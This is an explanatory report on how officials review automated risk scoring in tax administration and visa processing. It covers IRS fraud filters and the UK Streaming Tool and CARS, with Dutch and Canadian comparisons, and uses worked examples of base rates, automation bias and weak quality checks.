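# Human review of automated decisions in border control and tax administration

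## How software and officials share decisions at the border and in tax

Human review of automated decisions means that an official examines what software has produced about a person, before or after the result takes effect. Border agencies and tax authorities rely heavily on it. They handle millions of applications, journeys and tax returns a year, most of which are in order, and use software to pick out the few that deserve an official's attention, such as a visa application with forged bank statements or a refund claim filed under a stolen name. In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, a legal study of European migration and asylum systems, Palmiotto (2024) notes that when such a tool raises concerns about people's rights, governments defend it by arguing that it does not make the final decision.

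According to the OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026), over 90% of the 50-odd countries in the organisation's tax forum had introduced artificial intelligence (AI) in tax administration by 2023 or were doing so, up from a little over 40% in 2018. They use it most to detect fraud and evasion, and also widely to assess risk.

An automated decision is one that affects a person and that software makes without an official weighing the case. Decision support is software that scores, sorts or recommends while an official remains formally responsible. The distinction is clear in principle but much less clear in practice. If an official confirms every recommendation without reading it, the results are the same as if the software had decided alone. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for the EU's own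 institutions, borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this arrangement.

### The stages of a decision

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), described the stages a United States tax return goes through in *IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity Theft* (2026). The IRS first collects data from the return and from the forms on which employers, pension funds and others report what they paid. It then compares the two sets of records to find people whose entries appear inconsistent, a step called data matching. Matching works only if both sets have arrived. In the 2024 filing season, the IRS did not yet have the payer's form for 15 million of the 20 million returns that reported pension and similar income, because payers had until the end of March to send it.

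Next, filters (76 in the 2025 season) screen each return for signs that someone has filed in another person's name. Many systems elsewhere assign a risk score at this stage, a number or colour that shows how likely error, fraud or a breach is. If a return meets a filter's criteria, the IRS generally holds the refund before any official speaks to the filer. It then runs further data checks on the held returns. If these confirm the filer's identity, the IRS releases the return without contacting anyone, as it did 955,000 times in 2024 and the first eleven months of 2025. Otherwise it sends the filer a letter, and the filer must prove their identity online, by telephone, by post or in person. If the filer cannot, the IRS takes the return out of processing and marks the account.

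A residence application passes through similar stages. After Brexit, European residents of the United Kingdom had to apply to stay under the EU Settlement Scheme, which had received more than 7.2 million applications by March 2023. Palmiotto describes how software sorted the applications by complexity and assigned them to caseworkers, with harder cases going to more senior staff. Sorting cases by risk or complexity to decide who examines them and how closely is called triage, a term from medicine. The caseworker then grants or refuses the application, the authority notifies the applicant, and an applicant who disagrees can ask for reconsideration or appeal.

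People disagree about how much triage matters. The European Commission has treated automated case allocation as low risk, reasoning that officials who receive an unsuitable case can pass it on manually. Palmiotto objects by comparing it to hospital triage, where a patient who needs urgent care but gets a green tag instead of a red one may come to serious harm, even though a doctor makes every later decision. Binns and Veale make the more general point in *Is That Your Final Decision?* that an early automated step can rule out some outcomes even when humans are involved in later steps. This seems right, at least where the sorting also determines how much suspicion or time a case receives. If it only determines which official gets the case, the Commission's view is easier to accept.

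### Where the official stands

Officials have the best chance of preventing harm when they review a case before anything happens to the person, and the EDPS believes oversight can matter most at this point. Some authorities reserve this review for unfavourable decisions. Norway's immigration directorate lets software approve certain family-immigration and citizenship applications on its own, while a caseworker assesses every application that the software does not approve.

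Review after a decision has taken effect is a weaker protection, because the benefit has already stopped or the traveller has missed the flight, and the official can only put things right afterwards. Review on complaint is weaker still. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, objects that it leaves the burden with people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means and knowledge to ask for a review. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that the software is accurate. Those who do ask may wait a long time.

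An official, usually a manager, can also recheck a sample of decisions already made, a practice known as quality assurance. This can expose a faulty rule that no single file would reveal. But if the manager checks one case in ten, nine in ten of the people with a wrong decision do not benefit directly unless the authority reopens the other files.

Human involvement at any of these points is meaningful only if the official has the authority, information, competence and time to reach a different result. Under the United Kingdom's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision made without meaningful human involvement is "solely" automated.

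### Rules, scores and learned models

The software may use fixed rules, statistical scoring or machine learning. A fixed rule is an instruction written by a person, such as "stop the payment if the travel record shows a departure and no return". In statistical scoring, an analyst uses past cases to estimate how strongly certain features went together with error or fraud, and gives each feature a weight. The program then adds up the weights for every new case. Machine learning also uses past cases, but the program itself finds the combinations of features that predict the outcome. There may be so many combinations that its developers cannot say in plain words why one person scored higher than another.

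The lines between these kinds are not sharp, and some laws depend on them. The EU's AI Act covers only what it defines as an AI system, which excludes programs that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons", as the law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025). Logistic regression, a standard method of statistical scoring, falls in between. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that the Commission's guidelines exclude it only when it is used to speed up or improve other calculations, and that the Act covers it when it is used in decisions about people.

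A system's complexity is a poor guide to how much damage it can do, since many of the failures in public administration involved simple rules. *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* (Lazarus, 2023) describes how Australia's social security agency, Centrelink, took a person's annual income from the tax office and averaged it into fortnights under the Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019. Centrelink then compared the average with what the person had declared. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job, and claimed benefit in the second half with no earnings would have an average of A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. That person would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefit. The debt would not exist, even though the arithmetic was correct. A rule like this may even be harder to question than an opaque model, because each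 step looks sensible and the official's screen never shows the mistaken assumption that earnings are steady.

### False flags and base rates

Even good software will wrongly flag many people when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose an authority holds records on 1,000,000 people, of whom 1%, or 10,000, are ineligible for what they receive. Its software flags 90% of the ineligible people and 2% of the eligible ones. It correctly flags 9,000 people, but it also wrongly flags 19,800 of the 990,000 eligible people. These wrong flags are called false positives. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 9,000 out of 28,800, or 31%.

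In symbols, if *b* is the base rate (the share of ineligible people in the whole population), *d* the share of them that the software flags, and *f* the share of eligible people that it flags, then

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The base rate does most of the work. With the same software and a population in which 10% are ineligible, precision would be 83%.

If a reviewer examines all 28,800 flags, removes 80% of the false ones and keeps 95% of the correct ones, precision rises to about 68%. If a less attentive reviewer keeps 95% of the correct flags but removes only 10% of the false ones, precision stays close to its level before review.

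| | Correct flags left | False flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| Reviewer removes 80% of false flags | 8,550 | 3,960 | 68% |
| Reviewer removes 10% of false flags | 8,550 | 17,820 | 32% |

The careful reviewer still leaves 3,960 people wrongly flagged and clears 450 ineligible people. The software missed another 1,000 ineligible people, so they were never reviewed. The careful reviewer overrode the software (departed from its output) in 57% of cases, and the inattentive one in 8%. Two thirds of the flags that survive the inattentive review are wrong, even though an authority could present the 92% agreement between its staff and its software as a sign of accuracy. A high override rate also proves little by itself, because review improves precision only if the reviewer can tell correct flags from wrong ones. A reviewer who threw out 57% of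 the flags at random would leave precision at 31%.

TIGTA reports that 52% of the returns that the identity theft filters selected in the 2024 processing year were legitimate. The same filters caught 2.4 million legitimate returns in calendar year 2024, or 1.4% of all returns filed. An authority can choose which percentage to publish. At the border, the EU's highest court has cited an estimate that automated analysis of air passenger data wrongly identifies five of every six people it flags, according to EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*.

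The term "false positive rate" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2019), which helps taxpayers in disputes with the IRS, reported a rate of 81% for one set of fraud filters in 2018, meaning that 81% of the flagged returns were legitimate. Statisticians normally use the term for the share of all legitimate cases that a test flags. In the invented example, that share is 2%, while the rate under the IRS's definition would be 69%.

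Widening a filter tends to lower its precision. The IRS changed its criteria for one group of taxpayers, whose description TIGTA blacked out, and the number of returns selected from that group rose from 78,000 to 263,000 in a year. The share of selected returns that were legitimate rose from 22% to 50%. By those figures, the number of legitimate returns selected rose nearly eightfold, while the number of other returns selected roughly doubled.

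### Automation bias and confirmation bias

One reason a reviewer might remove 10% of the false flags rather than 80% is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds, described in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring. A tax official makes an error of commission by confirming a flag that the payslips in the file refute, and an error of omission by passing a fraudulent return because no flag appeared. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), American military cadets were less prone to it than the general public.

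Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and credit evidence that fits a view already held. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes it in doctors who give too much weight to findings that support their first diagnosis and ignore those that refute it. A risk rating can have the same effect as a first diagnosis. An official who opens a visa file marked high risk may read it thoroughly, with no sign of blind trust in the software, yet find a gap in the bank statements suspicious when they would have overlooked it in a low-risk file. Giving officials more time would not obviously help, since they may spend it looking for further grounds to refuse. Hiding the rating until the official has formed a view might help more.

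### Questions to put to each case

If the screen shows only the records that produced the flag, the reviewer cannot tell a false flag from a correct one. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) calls for a plain-language account of the reasoning behind each output and an indication of the system's confidence. But the EDPS warns elsewhere that a fluent explanation can mislead. For a benefit claim, an independent document such as a payslip or a school letter is probably more useful.

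Spending ten minutes on each of the 28,800 flags in the example would occupy about three officials for a year, and spending an hour on each would occupy eighteen. Authorities usually buy such software to save staff time, so the budget for review is under pressure from the start. The checklist therefore proposes a maximum workload for each shift.

Reviewers may also accept a program's decision because disagreeing is harder or riskier than agreeing. Poland's employment offices used a program from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the right to change the category, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes for fear of scrutiny from above. In Robodebt, targets rewarded staff for the number of debt notices they issued. Even a form that requires written reasons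 for an override, but not for agreement, is enough to push a busy office towards agreeing.

The EDPS checklist recommends that organisations record and analyse every override by reviewers, sample their decision logs, and have at least two people independently examine decisions with serious effects. A manager who rechecks only the overrides will miss the false flags that staff accepted, and will teach staff that agreeing with the software is safer.

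The last question is what happens to the person during the review. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the IRS held legitimate refunds for about 40 days in 2018. In the United Kingdom, the Home Office has used a tool since 2019 to detect sham marriages by sorting couples who plan to marry into red and green groups. Palmiotto reports that a high-risk result could bring interviews, home visits and a delay of up to seventy days. In the invented example, the careful reviewer clears 15,840 people. They may never learn that the software flagged them if payment continues during the review, but if payment stops at the flag, each of them goes without the money until the review ends.

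## The United Kingdom's traffic-light rating of visa applications, 2015 to 2020

UK Visas and Immigration, the part of the Home Office that decides visa applications, handled about 2.9 million of them in the year to March 2016, over three quarters of them for short visits. It had spent almost a decade closing small visa sections abroad and moving their work into larger centres, so an officer in Croydon, London, might decide applications from Algiers or St Petersburg without having worked in either city. From 2015 the Home Office used software called the Streaming Tool, which rated each application green, amber or red before an officer decided it.

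### How an application got its colour

In *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, Bolt (2017), then Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, described how visa applications were processed. The applicant filled in a form online, then gave fingerprints and handed over documents at a contractor's office. A clerk entered the application, and the rating tool ran it through a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions. Green meant low risk, often because the applicant had kept to the rules before. Amber meant that the evidence was thin or evenly balanced, and red meant that the applicant's circumstances made a refusal more likely. Istanbul also had a "Super Green" rating for applications that needed little or no judgement, and more junior staff could decide these.

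The Home Office based the ratings on records of past immigration abuse, such as visitors breaking the conditions of their visas, and updated them with intelligence and feedback from officers. Neal (2023), a later chief inspector, reported in *An inspection of visit visa operations* that the tool also used nationality. British equality law generally forbids officials to treat people worse because of their nationality, but a minister can authorise closer scrutiny of particular nationalities, and such an authorisation was in force. Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office admitted it had a list of countries it considered riskier but would not name them.

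Staff in Croydon told Bolt's inspectors that temporarily deleting a single question had turned some normally green applications amber. The change created work because amber and red applications needed more scrutiny, which the Home Office calls enrichment. An officer might verify a document, telephone an employer or interview the applicant's sponsor in the United Kingdom.

Critics believed that the tool's effects also fed back into its ratings. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020) describes the argument the chambers' barristers made in court papers that officers were more likely to refuse applicants of a "suspect" nationality, and that the Home Office then used the high refusal rate to justify keeping that nationality on the list.

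This could happen without any real difference between two countries. Suppose 10,000 people apply from each, and 10% of each group have a flaw in their papers that would justify refusal. Officers check the first group, rated green, quickly and find 30% of the flaws, so they refuse 300 people. They check the second group, rated red, closely and find 80%, so they refuse 800. If the next update counts refusals as evidence of risk, the second country looks nearly three times as risky as the first. Records of what visitors did after arrival are less prone to this problem because they do not depend on how closely a visa officer looked. Neither the inspectors nor the claimants published how much weight refusals carried in the ratings, so the size of the effect is unknown.

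### What inspectors found in Croydon and Istanbul

Bolt's team inspected two decision-making centres between November 2016 and March 2017. They asked each centre for 160 files, half for family visits and half for settlement, with equal numbers of grants and refusals. On site they drew another 50 visit refusals from each centre. After they dropped the files that were out of scope, 409 remained. Well over half of these were refusals, so the sample's error rates do not apply to visa applications in general.

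The inspectors also obtained the outcome of every visit application that Croydon decided in January and February 2017, which is better evidence on the tool itself.

| Rating | Applications | Granted | Refused | Daily benchmark per officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81.1% | 18.9% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 48.6% | 51.4% | 25 |

Under the benchmarks, an application's colour also determined how much time it got. An officer who kept to them in a seven-hour day would spend under six minutes on a green application and about 17 on a red one.

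Istanbul had similar benchmarks, and its officers often far exceeded them. They averaged 92 visit decisions a day in June 2016, 117 in October and a peak of 137 in November, or about three minutes per decision. Managers explained that they had borrowed decision makers from elsewhere and that some staff may have worked slightly longer days. Officers may therefore have had a little longer for each decision, but hardly enough time to read a set of bank statements carefully.

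### Did officers follow the colours?

The Croydon figures partly support the view that officers used their own judgement. In two months they granted about 3,120 red applications and refused about 490 green ones. In settlement cases they granted 72% of the red applications and 62.5% of the amber ones, the reverse of what one would expect from the ratings. Some staff told the inspectors that the rating was usually right but only a guide.

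But a rating can influence officers even if it does not bind them. Officers refused red visit applications at 14 times the rate of green ones. Either a tool that was good at spotting weak applications or confirmation bias among officers could produce a gap like this, so the outcome figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Giving officers the same files with the colours hidden or swapped would be a better test, but the inspectors did not do this. They did notice that managers appeared to use the colour to justify particular decisions that the inspectors disputed.

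The system of checks is stronger evidence of a problem. An officer needed a manager's approval to grant a red application, and a manager also had to check any refusal of a green one. Croydon had over 3,600 of these departures from the rating in the two months. It had five managers to check them instead of the agreed eight, so each had 17 or 18 to check every working day on top of their other duties.

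No rule required managers to check a decision just because it agreed with the colour. Croydon's managers said they had also been unable to do any random sampling. The roughly 13,070 green applications that officers granted, more than half of all the centre's visit decisions in the period, therefore went largely unchecked. So did many of the 3,300 red refusals, although managers had to review some for other reasons, such as suspected deception. Officers under pressure to reach 75 decisions a day had an obvious reason to agree with the tool.

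A later check would have been difficult in any case. Under the guidance, officers who granted a green application were to rely on a written note instead of keeping copies of documents. The inspectors read 40 of these notes from visit applications granted at Croydon, and 25 were incomplete or generic. In 81 of the 409 cases across both centres, the inspectors could not confirm from the papers on file that the decision was reasonable.

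Some refusals were clearly poor decisions. The inspectors disputed 16 of the 99 visit refusals they sampled on site. The Home Office reversed six of these, agreed to reassess seven and stood by three. In one case, a delivery driver in Israel had applied to visit with his wife and son on a trip that his employer, a large soft drinks company, was giving to 700 staff and relatives. Officials contacted the employer, who confirmed everything, yet the officer refused the visa for lack of evidence about the driver's income and his employer's finances. By the time the Home Office changed its mind, the group had travelled without him. The employer would not pay for another trip, and the Home Office then refused him a second time. Bolt does not give the colour of this application, so the case is not evidence that the tool caused bias, but it does show that an official can ignore the right information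 even after receiving it.

Bolt recommended that the Home Office address confirmation bias in its checks on green-rated applications that were granted. This would catch visas given to the wrong people, but it would not help applicants wrongly refused after a red rating, who arguably had more to lose from the same bias.

### The Home Office's reply

The Home Office rejected this recommendation in its published response to the inspection. It said the colour did not determine the outcome, because an officer had to assess every application against the Immigration Rules. It also cited new checks, introduced in April 2017 after the inspection had ended. These covered samples from all three colours and a daily random check that would include granted green applications.

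The point about the Immigration Rules is weak because it describes what officers had to do, while Bolt was concerned about how they might read the evidence as they did it. The new checks are a better answer because they randomly sample decisions that agree with the rating, which the old system did not do, though busy centres may not have carried them out. Six years later a Home Office manager told Neal's inspectors that under the old system "red was refuse and green was issue". This exaggerates what happened in Croydon, where officers granted nearly half of the red applications, but it suggests that staff understood the colours in a way that is hard to reconcile with the department's denial.

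### The legal challenge of 2020

*Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* (Trendall, 2020) reports that in June 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and Foxglove, a non-profit that brings legal cases about technology, challenged the tool in the High Court. They argued that its use of nationality was direct race discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. They also argued that the feedback loop made the tool irrational, and that the tool encouraged confirmation bias in officials.

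The government's lawyers wrote on 3 August that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). The redesign would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality. But the lawyers added that this did not mean the Home Secretary accepted the allegations, according to the letter quoted in ITPro's *Home Office to scrap 'racist' AI tool for visa applications*. The suspension took effect that week, before any hearing.

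No court ever ruled on the Streaming Tool. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* presents the outcome as a victory, and in practice it was, since the claimants had asked for the tool to be halted. They had also asked the court to declare it unlawful, which would probably have required a judge to decide whether the ministerial authorisation covered the tool's use of nationality. The withdrawal left that question open. The timing may have made it easier for the Home Office to give way. Senior managers later acknowledged to Neal's inspectors that the pandemic, which had sharply cut visa applications, was a convenient time to replace the tool.

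### Four attributes instead of three colours

The replacement, introduced in August 2020, was the Application Complexity Routing Solution (ACRS). It began as a manual exercise in which clerks read each form and looked for four attributes:

- The applicant had travelled to the United Kingdom or Ireland, or lived in the Schengen area or European Economic Area, in the past five years.
- The trip would cost the applicant no more than 10% of their stated annual income.
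- The applicant or the person paying had been in work for the past two years.
- The applicant planned to stay for less than a month.

An application with at least three of these attributes was "non-complex" and went to a junior officer, while any other was "complex" and went to a more senior one. For example, a first-time traveller with a steady job who planned a two-week trip costing 8% of a year's income would have three attributes. If the trip cost 12%, the same person would have two, and the application would be complex.

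Nationality no longer appeared in the questions, but it could still affect the results because wages differ greatly between countries. A £1,500 trip would pass the income test for someone who earned £15,000 a year but fail it for someone who earned £10,000. Unlike with the Streaming Tool, anyone could read the four attributes and work out where an application would go.

This openness lasted about fourteen months. On 30 October 2021 the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities whose applications officials could examine more rigorously, again under a ministerial authorisation. A nationality can be listed because of how many of its members have claimed asylum or how often their applications are refused for deception, such as false documents. Counting only refusals for deception is narrower than counting all refusals, but officials who check one nationality's documents more closely will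 tend to find more forgeries, so some of the old feedback loop may remain.

In November 2021 the Home Office renamed the process the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS) and moved it into a database that automated part of the sorting. Staff also loaded the database with risk profiles, which combine nationality with other details. One example in the published guidance is first-time travellers of a listed nationality who work for a particular employer and have been submitting forged bank statements. Applications that match a profile go to a senior officer and may get extra checks.

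### What the 2023 inspection praised and criticised

Neal's team visited Croydon and Liverpool in January 2023 and took a random sample of 100 visit applications from those received worldwide on 1 November 2022. CARS had routed 96 of them correctly. This means that the system and its clerks had applied the criteria properly, but it does not show that the criteria picked out the right people. In 81 cases the inspectors found no sign that the routing had influenced the decision. In the other 19 the officer had written that they had taken the routing into account. Staff called this standard wording, and the Home Office said the wording recorded that an officer of the right grade had decided the case.

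Officers insisted that they ignored the routing, and those the inspectors watched did not appear to consult it. The new label "complex" probably influences officers less than "red" did, because it suggests that a file needs more work rather than that the applicant should be refused. Neal also judged the department's equality impact assessments to be generally very good, and concluded that the system appeared to comply with equality law.

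The inspectors were less satisfied with the risk profiles. There were 42 at the end of 2022, and all but one sent applications to the complex queue. One covered everyone of a particular nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a particular place. The Home Office justified it by saying that around 6% of people who matched had claimed asylum after getting a visa. The profile did not specify any extra check that might distinguish them from the other 94% or so.

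Some staff had gone further than the policy allowed. One centre referred all first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker, and the inspectors could not establish a legal basis for this. Some staff also ignored non-complex results for applications from certain visa offices. The Home Office also routed applicants by age, which its published policy did not mention. Five of the ten equality assessments that the inspectors read closely cited Wikipedia for statistics.

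Applications labelled complex tended to take longer, even when the visa was granted. Of the applications received on 1 November 2022, officers decided 92% of the non-complex ones within the 15-working-day standard, but only 50% of the complex ones. The figure was 30% for applications that a junior officer had first looked at and then referred to a senior colleague as complex. All these applicants paid the same standard fee. Junior officers had a reason to avoid referring cases, because those cases did not count towards their daily target of 40 to 50.

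Checks on finished decisions remained weak. The policy now required managers to review 10% of both complex and non-complex decisions each day, including decisions that agreed with the routing. In practice, the number reviewed depended on who was available, and an influx of new staff had reduced it. In the sample of 100 decisions, managers or colleagues had reviewed 16, and the inspectors had concerns about the quality of two of those reviews.

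The Home Office (2023) accepted all five of Neal's recommendations and made CARS permanent. It reported that it had re-examined every risk profile immediately after the inspection and found that none needed to change.

### CARS since 2023

*An inspection of overstayers* (Tuckett, 2026), based on work between March and October 2025, reports that CARS now has over 200 risk profiles for visit visas. Yet CARS routed only 21% of the 4.2 million visit applications received between January 2024 and June 2025 as complex, compared with 42% on the day Neal's team examined. One day is a poor basis for a trend, but managers had told Neal's inspectors that they intended to be bolder in treating applications as non-complex.

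The Home Office still maintains that CARS does not make decisions. Tuckett's report finds that although CARS helps the department use its staff efficiently, its routing affects how much scrutiny an application receives. The report adds that people will inevitably mistrust the system while the profiles stay secret. The Home Office reasonably worries that applicants would tailor their forms to a published profile, but it could still publish how often people who match the profiles have complied with their visas.

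Officers still have little time for each application. They are expected to decide 22 to 35 complex visit applications a day, or 35 to 80 non-complex ones, depending on the countries involved. Extra checks often produce no result. Between January 2024 and June 2025, officials received no reply to 36,263 requests to verify documents for visit visas.

Managers now check at least a quarter of an experienced officer's non-complex visit decisions, and half of the complex ones, on one day each month. If the officer works 20 days a month at a steady pace, this comes to just over 1% of non-complex decisions and 2.5% of complex ones, before any additional sampling. Reviewers can also make mistakes. The inspectors examined the records of 100 people who had overstayed their visas. Five records showed a quality check, and in two of those a manager had overturned an officer's decision to refuse. Because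 the sample included only overstayers, it cannot show how often managers are right to overturn a refusal.

### The Dutch visa profiles

In April 2023 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper NRC revealed that the Dutch foreign ministry had also been scoring short-stay visa applicants by risk since 2015, using nationality, sex and age among other details. Applicants with high scores faced a more intensive examination, which could cause long delays. The ministry answered that officials decided every application and that the score affected only how closely they looked. The Home Office offered much the same defence in 2017. Both defences have the same weakness, since a warning on a file can affect how an official reads it.

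## Canada's sorting of visa applications and the courts' response

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), also points out to critics that officers make every refusal. Unlike the British and Dutch tools, its software can approve part of an application but cannot refuse one. IRCC uses two main tools on temporary visa applications, and they are often confused in public debate. One is a statistical model that sorts applications and approves part of the simplest ones. The other is Chinook, a spreadsheet in which officers read applications and write up their decisions. Most of the court cases are about Chinook, which makes no decisions itself.

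### From the online form to the officer

IRCC began sorting visitor visa applications from China and India this way in 2018 and added a model for all other countries in January 2022, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister. Every applicant must be both eligible and admissible. Eligible means that they meet the conditions of the visa, including that they will leave Canada when it ends. Admissible means that their security and criminal records allow them in.

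According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, the model approves the eligibility of routine applications, which officers would very likely have approved anyway. It sends all others to an officer, who assesses eligibility in full. An officer then checks the admissibility of every applicant, makes the final decision, and can overturn an automatic approval. Routine applications include those from some people who were approved to visit Canada in the past ten years, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022).

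Officers wrote some of the model's rules. Machine learning on past applications produced others, in the form of a decision tree. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the National Research Council, a federal research body, suggested trying more complex methods, but that IRCC kept decision trees because they are easier to explain. Applicants gain little from this simplicity because IRCC keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud.

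Das and colleagues found that IRCC, in its published assessment of the model, promises to withhold both the rules and the model's analysis from officers too. This improves on the British Streaming Tool, whose colour ratings officers could see. But an officer who receives a file with eligibility still undecided may guess that the model did not classify it as routine. IRCC trains officers not to treat this as a reason to refuse. It could test whether the training works by mixing some unmarked routine files with the complex ones and comparing the results.

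A separate program, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, searches for patterns in cases where officers have confirmed fraud. IRCC uses these patterns to choose new applications for extra verification. The department says the results do not go directly to the officers who decide the applications. The tool never recommends a refusal, but its use can still bring an applicant under suspicion.

### What Chinook shows and what disappears

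IRCC introduced Chinook in March 2018 because officers were losing time loading one screen after another in its case management system. IRCC's *Processing aids* explains that Chinook copies information from that system into a single window, where the officer reviews it and enters a decision, with reasons for any refusal. Chinook then transfers what the officer entered to the case management system. IRCC says the tool uses no artificial intelligence and has raised the number of applications processed by up to 35%, depending on the office.

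The law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Chinook* says the software can display up to 1,000 files together and has a built-in generator that helps officers produce notes. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) says officers can enter "indicators" to warn colleagues of trends, and the window also displays annotations from automated tools. IRCC's examples of annotations are harmless, such as a note that the applicant is a minor, but an indicator might not be.

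The case system keeps the decision and the reasons for refusal. The officer's working notes disappear when the Excel file closes, according to McCarthy Tétrault, and IRCC does not keep the spreadsheets. A judge reviewing a refusal can therefore read the application and the reasons but cannot see what was on the officer's screen.

In *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, Jagannathan quotes Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer who points to internal IRCC figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes reviewing each temporary-residence application. If that is right, the review takes about a third of the time Croydon's targets allowed for a green application.

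### Approving without refusing

Automating only approvals limits the harm from machine errors. An officer may still notice if the model wrongly approves someone, and an applicant whose good application it fails to recognise gets the same review that everyone got before automation. For some simple cases, including electronic travel authorisations, IRCC goes further and lets software make the whole approval decision.

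But applicants whose files go to an officer for a full review also face a risk that others avoid, because the officer may misjudge their eligibility. Suppose 10,000 eligible people apply from each of two countries. The model approves 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, and officers wrongly refuse 5% of the eligible applicants they review.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused without the model | 500 | 500 |
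| Eligible applicants reviewed after the model is introduced | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| Wrongly refused if officers' error rate stays at 5% | 200 | 450 |
| Wrongly refused if it rises to 8% | 320 | 720 |

If officers' error rate stays the same, both groups are better off than before, but eligible people from country B are now more than twice as likely to be refused as those from country A. If officers become stricter because they expect only difficult files, eligible people from country B are worse off than they were without the model, even though the model refuses no one in either case.

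The model could also learn such a gap from past decisions. Jagannathan reports that a parliamentary committee investigated in 2022 why the approval rate for study permits had fallen as low as 27% among French-speaking Africans, and concluded that racial bias was a factor. This is not evidence against the visitor visa model, because IRCC sorts study permits using only rules written by officers, but it shows why past approvals are an uncertain guide to who deserves approval.

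The best evidence on delay comes from the sponsorship of spouses already in Canada, where IRCC introduced a similar tool in April 2021. The Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (2023) found that applications with automatic eligibility approval took 7.7 months on average, while the others took 9.5 months. The tool sent almost all Haitian applicants to manual review, and they waited twice as long for a decision. IRCC had intended to use some of the time saved to speed up the manual cases, but it had not moved enough staff to them or monitored whether the plan worked. The audit did not examine temporary visas, so it is evidence about this kind of tool but not about the visitor visa model itself.

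In its response, *PACP* (2023), IRCC argued that the tool neither put applications on hold nor gave routine ones priority. It said manual cases took longer because they often involved matters such as unfamiliar foreign documents or child custody. This probably explains part of the gap, as the auditors acknowledged, but IRCC had not measured how much. IRCC's argument about priority does not answer the auditors' finding that the department, under pressure to meet higher admission targets, was finishing the automatically approved cases faster and knew that others were being left behind. IRCC promised a report on the waiting times by January 2024, and a plan by April if more staff could narrow the gap.

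Delays can harm applicants even when their visas are approved. Das and colleagues studied posts from five immigration forums on Reddit and found applicants comparing refusals and waiting times to work out what officers wanted. One woman, whose baby was due in November, needed her parents' help but did not know whether applying again would hurt their chances. Forum users are not a representative sample, and the posts do not show how the model handled any application. Still, they make it hard to accept the official assessment, which rated the model's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

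### The directive and its assessments

That rating comes from a questionnaire required by the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, introduced in 2019. According to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Public Decision-making*, a legal summary of the June 2025 version, the directive covers systems developed or bought after 1 April 2020 that make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. Departments must tell people beforehand that they use such a system, explain how and why it contributed to a decision, and keep records. The directive is not binding law, but a court could take a breach into account when judging whether a decision was reasonable.

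The questionnaire, called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, scores a system and places it on one of four levels. The visitor visa model is at level 2, for moderate and reversible effects, which requires safeguards such as peer review, basic bias testing and the possibility of a human override. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, lists the seven assessments IRCC had published by September 2023. All seven were at level 2, even though one system could give Ukrainians final approval to travel without an officer and another searched for fraud.

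The visitor visa assessment mostly describes the arrangements for human review. It states that officers make the final decisions, that only officers can refuse applications, and that IRCC logs overrides. Das and colleagues note that only nine of the assessment's 65 questions about risk ask for a long answer, and that much of the supporting material is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often officers overturn automatic approvals. The peer review published with the assessment dates from 2018, before the directive and the model for the rest of the world. The portal entry, IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), acknowledges that it does not cover everything the directive requires.

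The rules also leave out some tools that affect how officers work. According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, a tool needs no assessment if it neither makes nor recommends a decision, which exempts the sorting of study permit applications. Chinook, as IRCC describes it, would also be exempt, but the department agreed to assess it after recommendations from a parliamentary committee. It expected to finish in the autumn of 2023, but its table of tools, which includes some launched in May 2024, still lists the assessment as "in progress".

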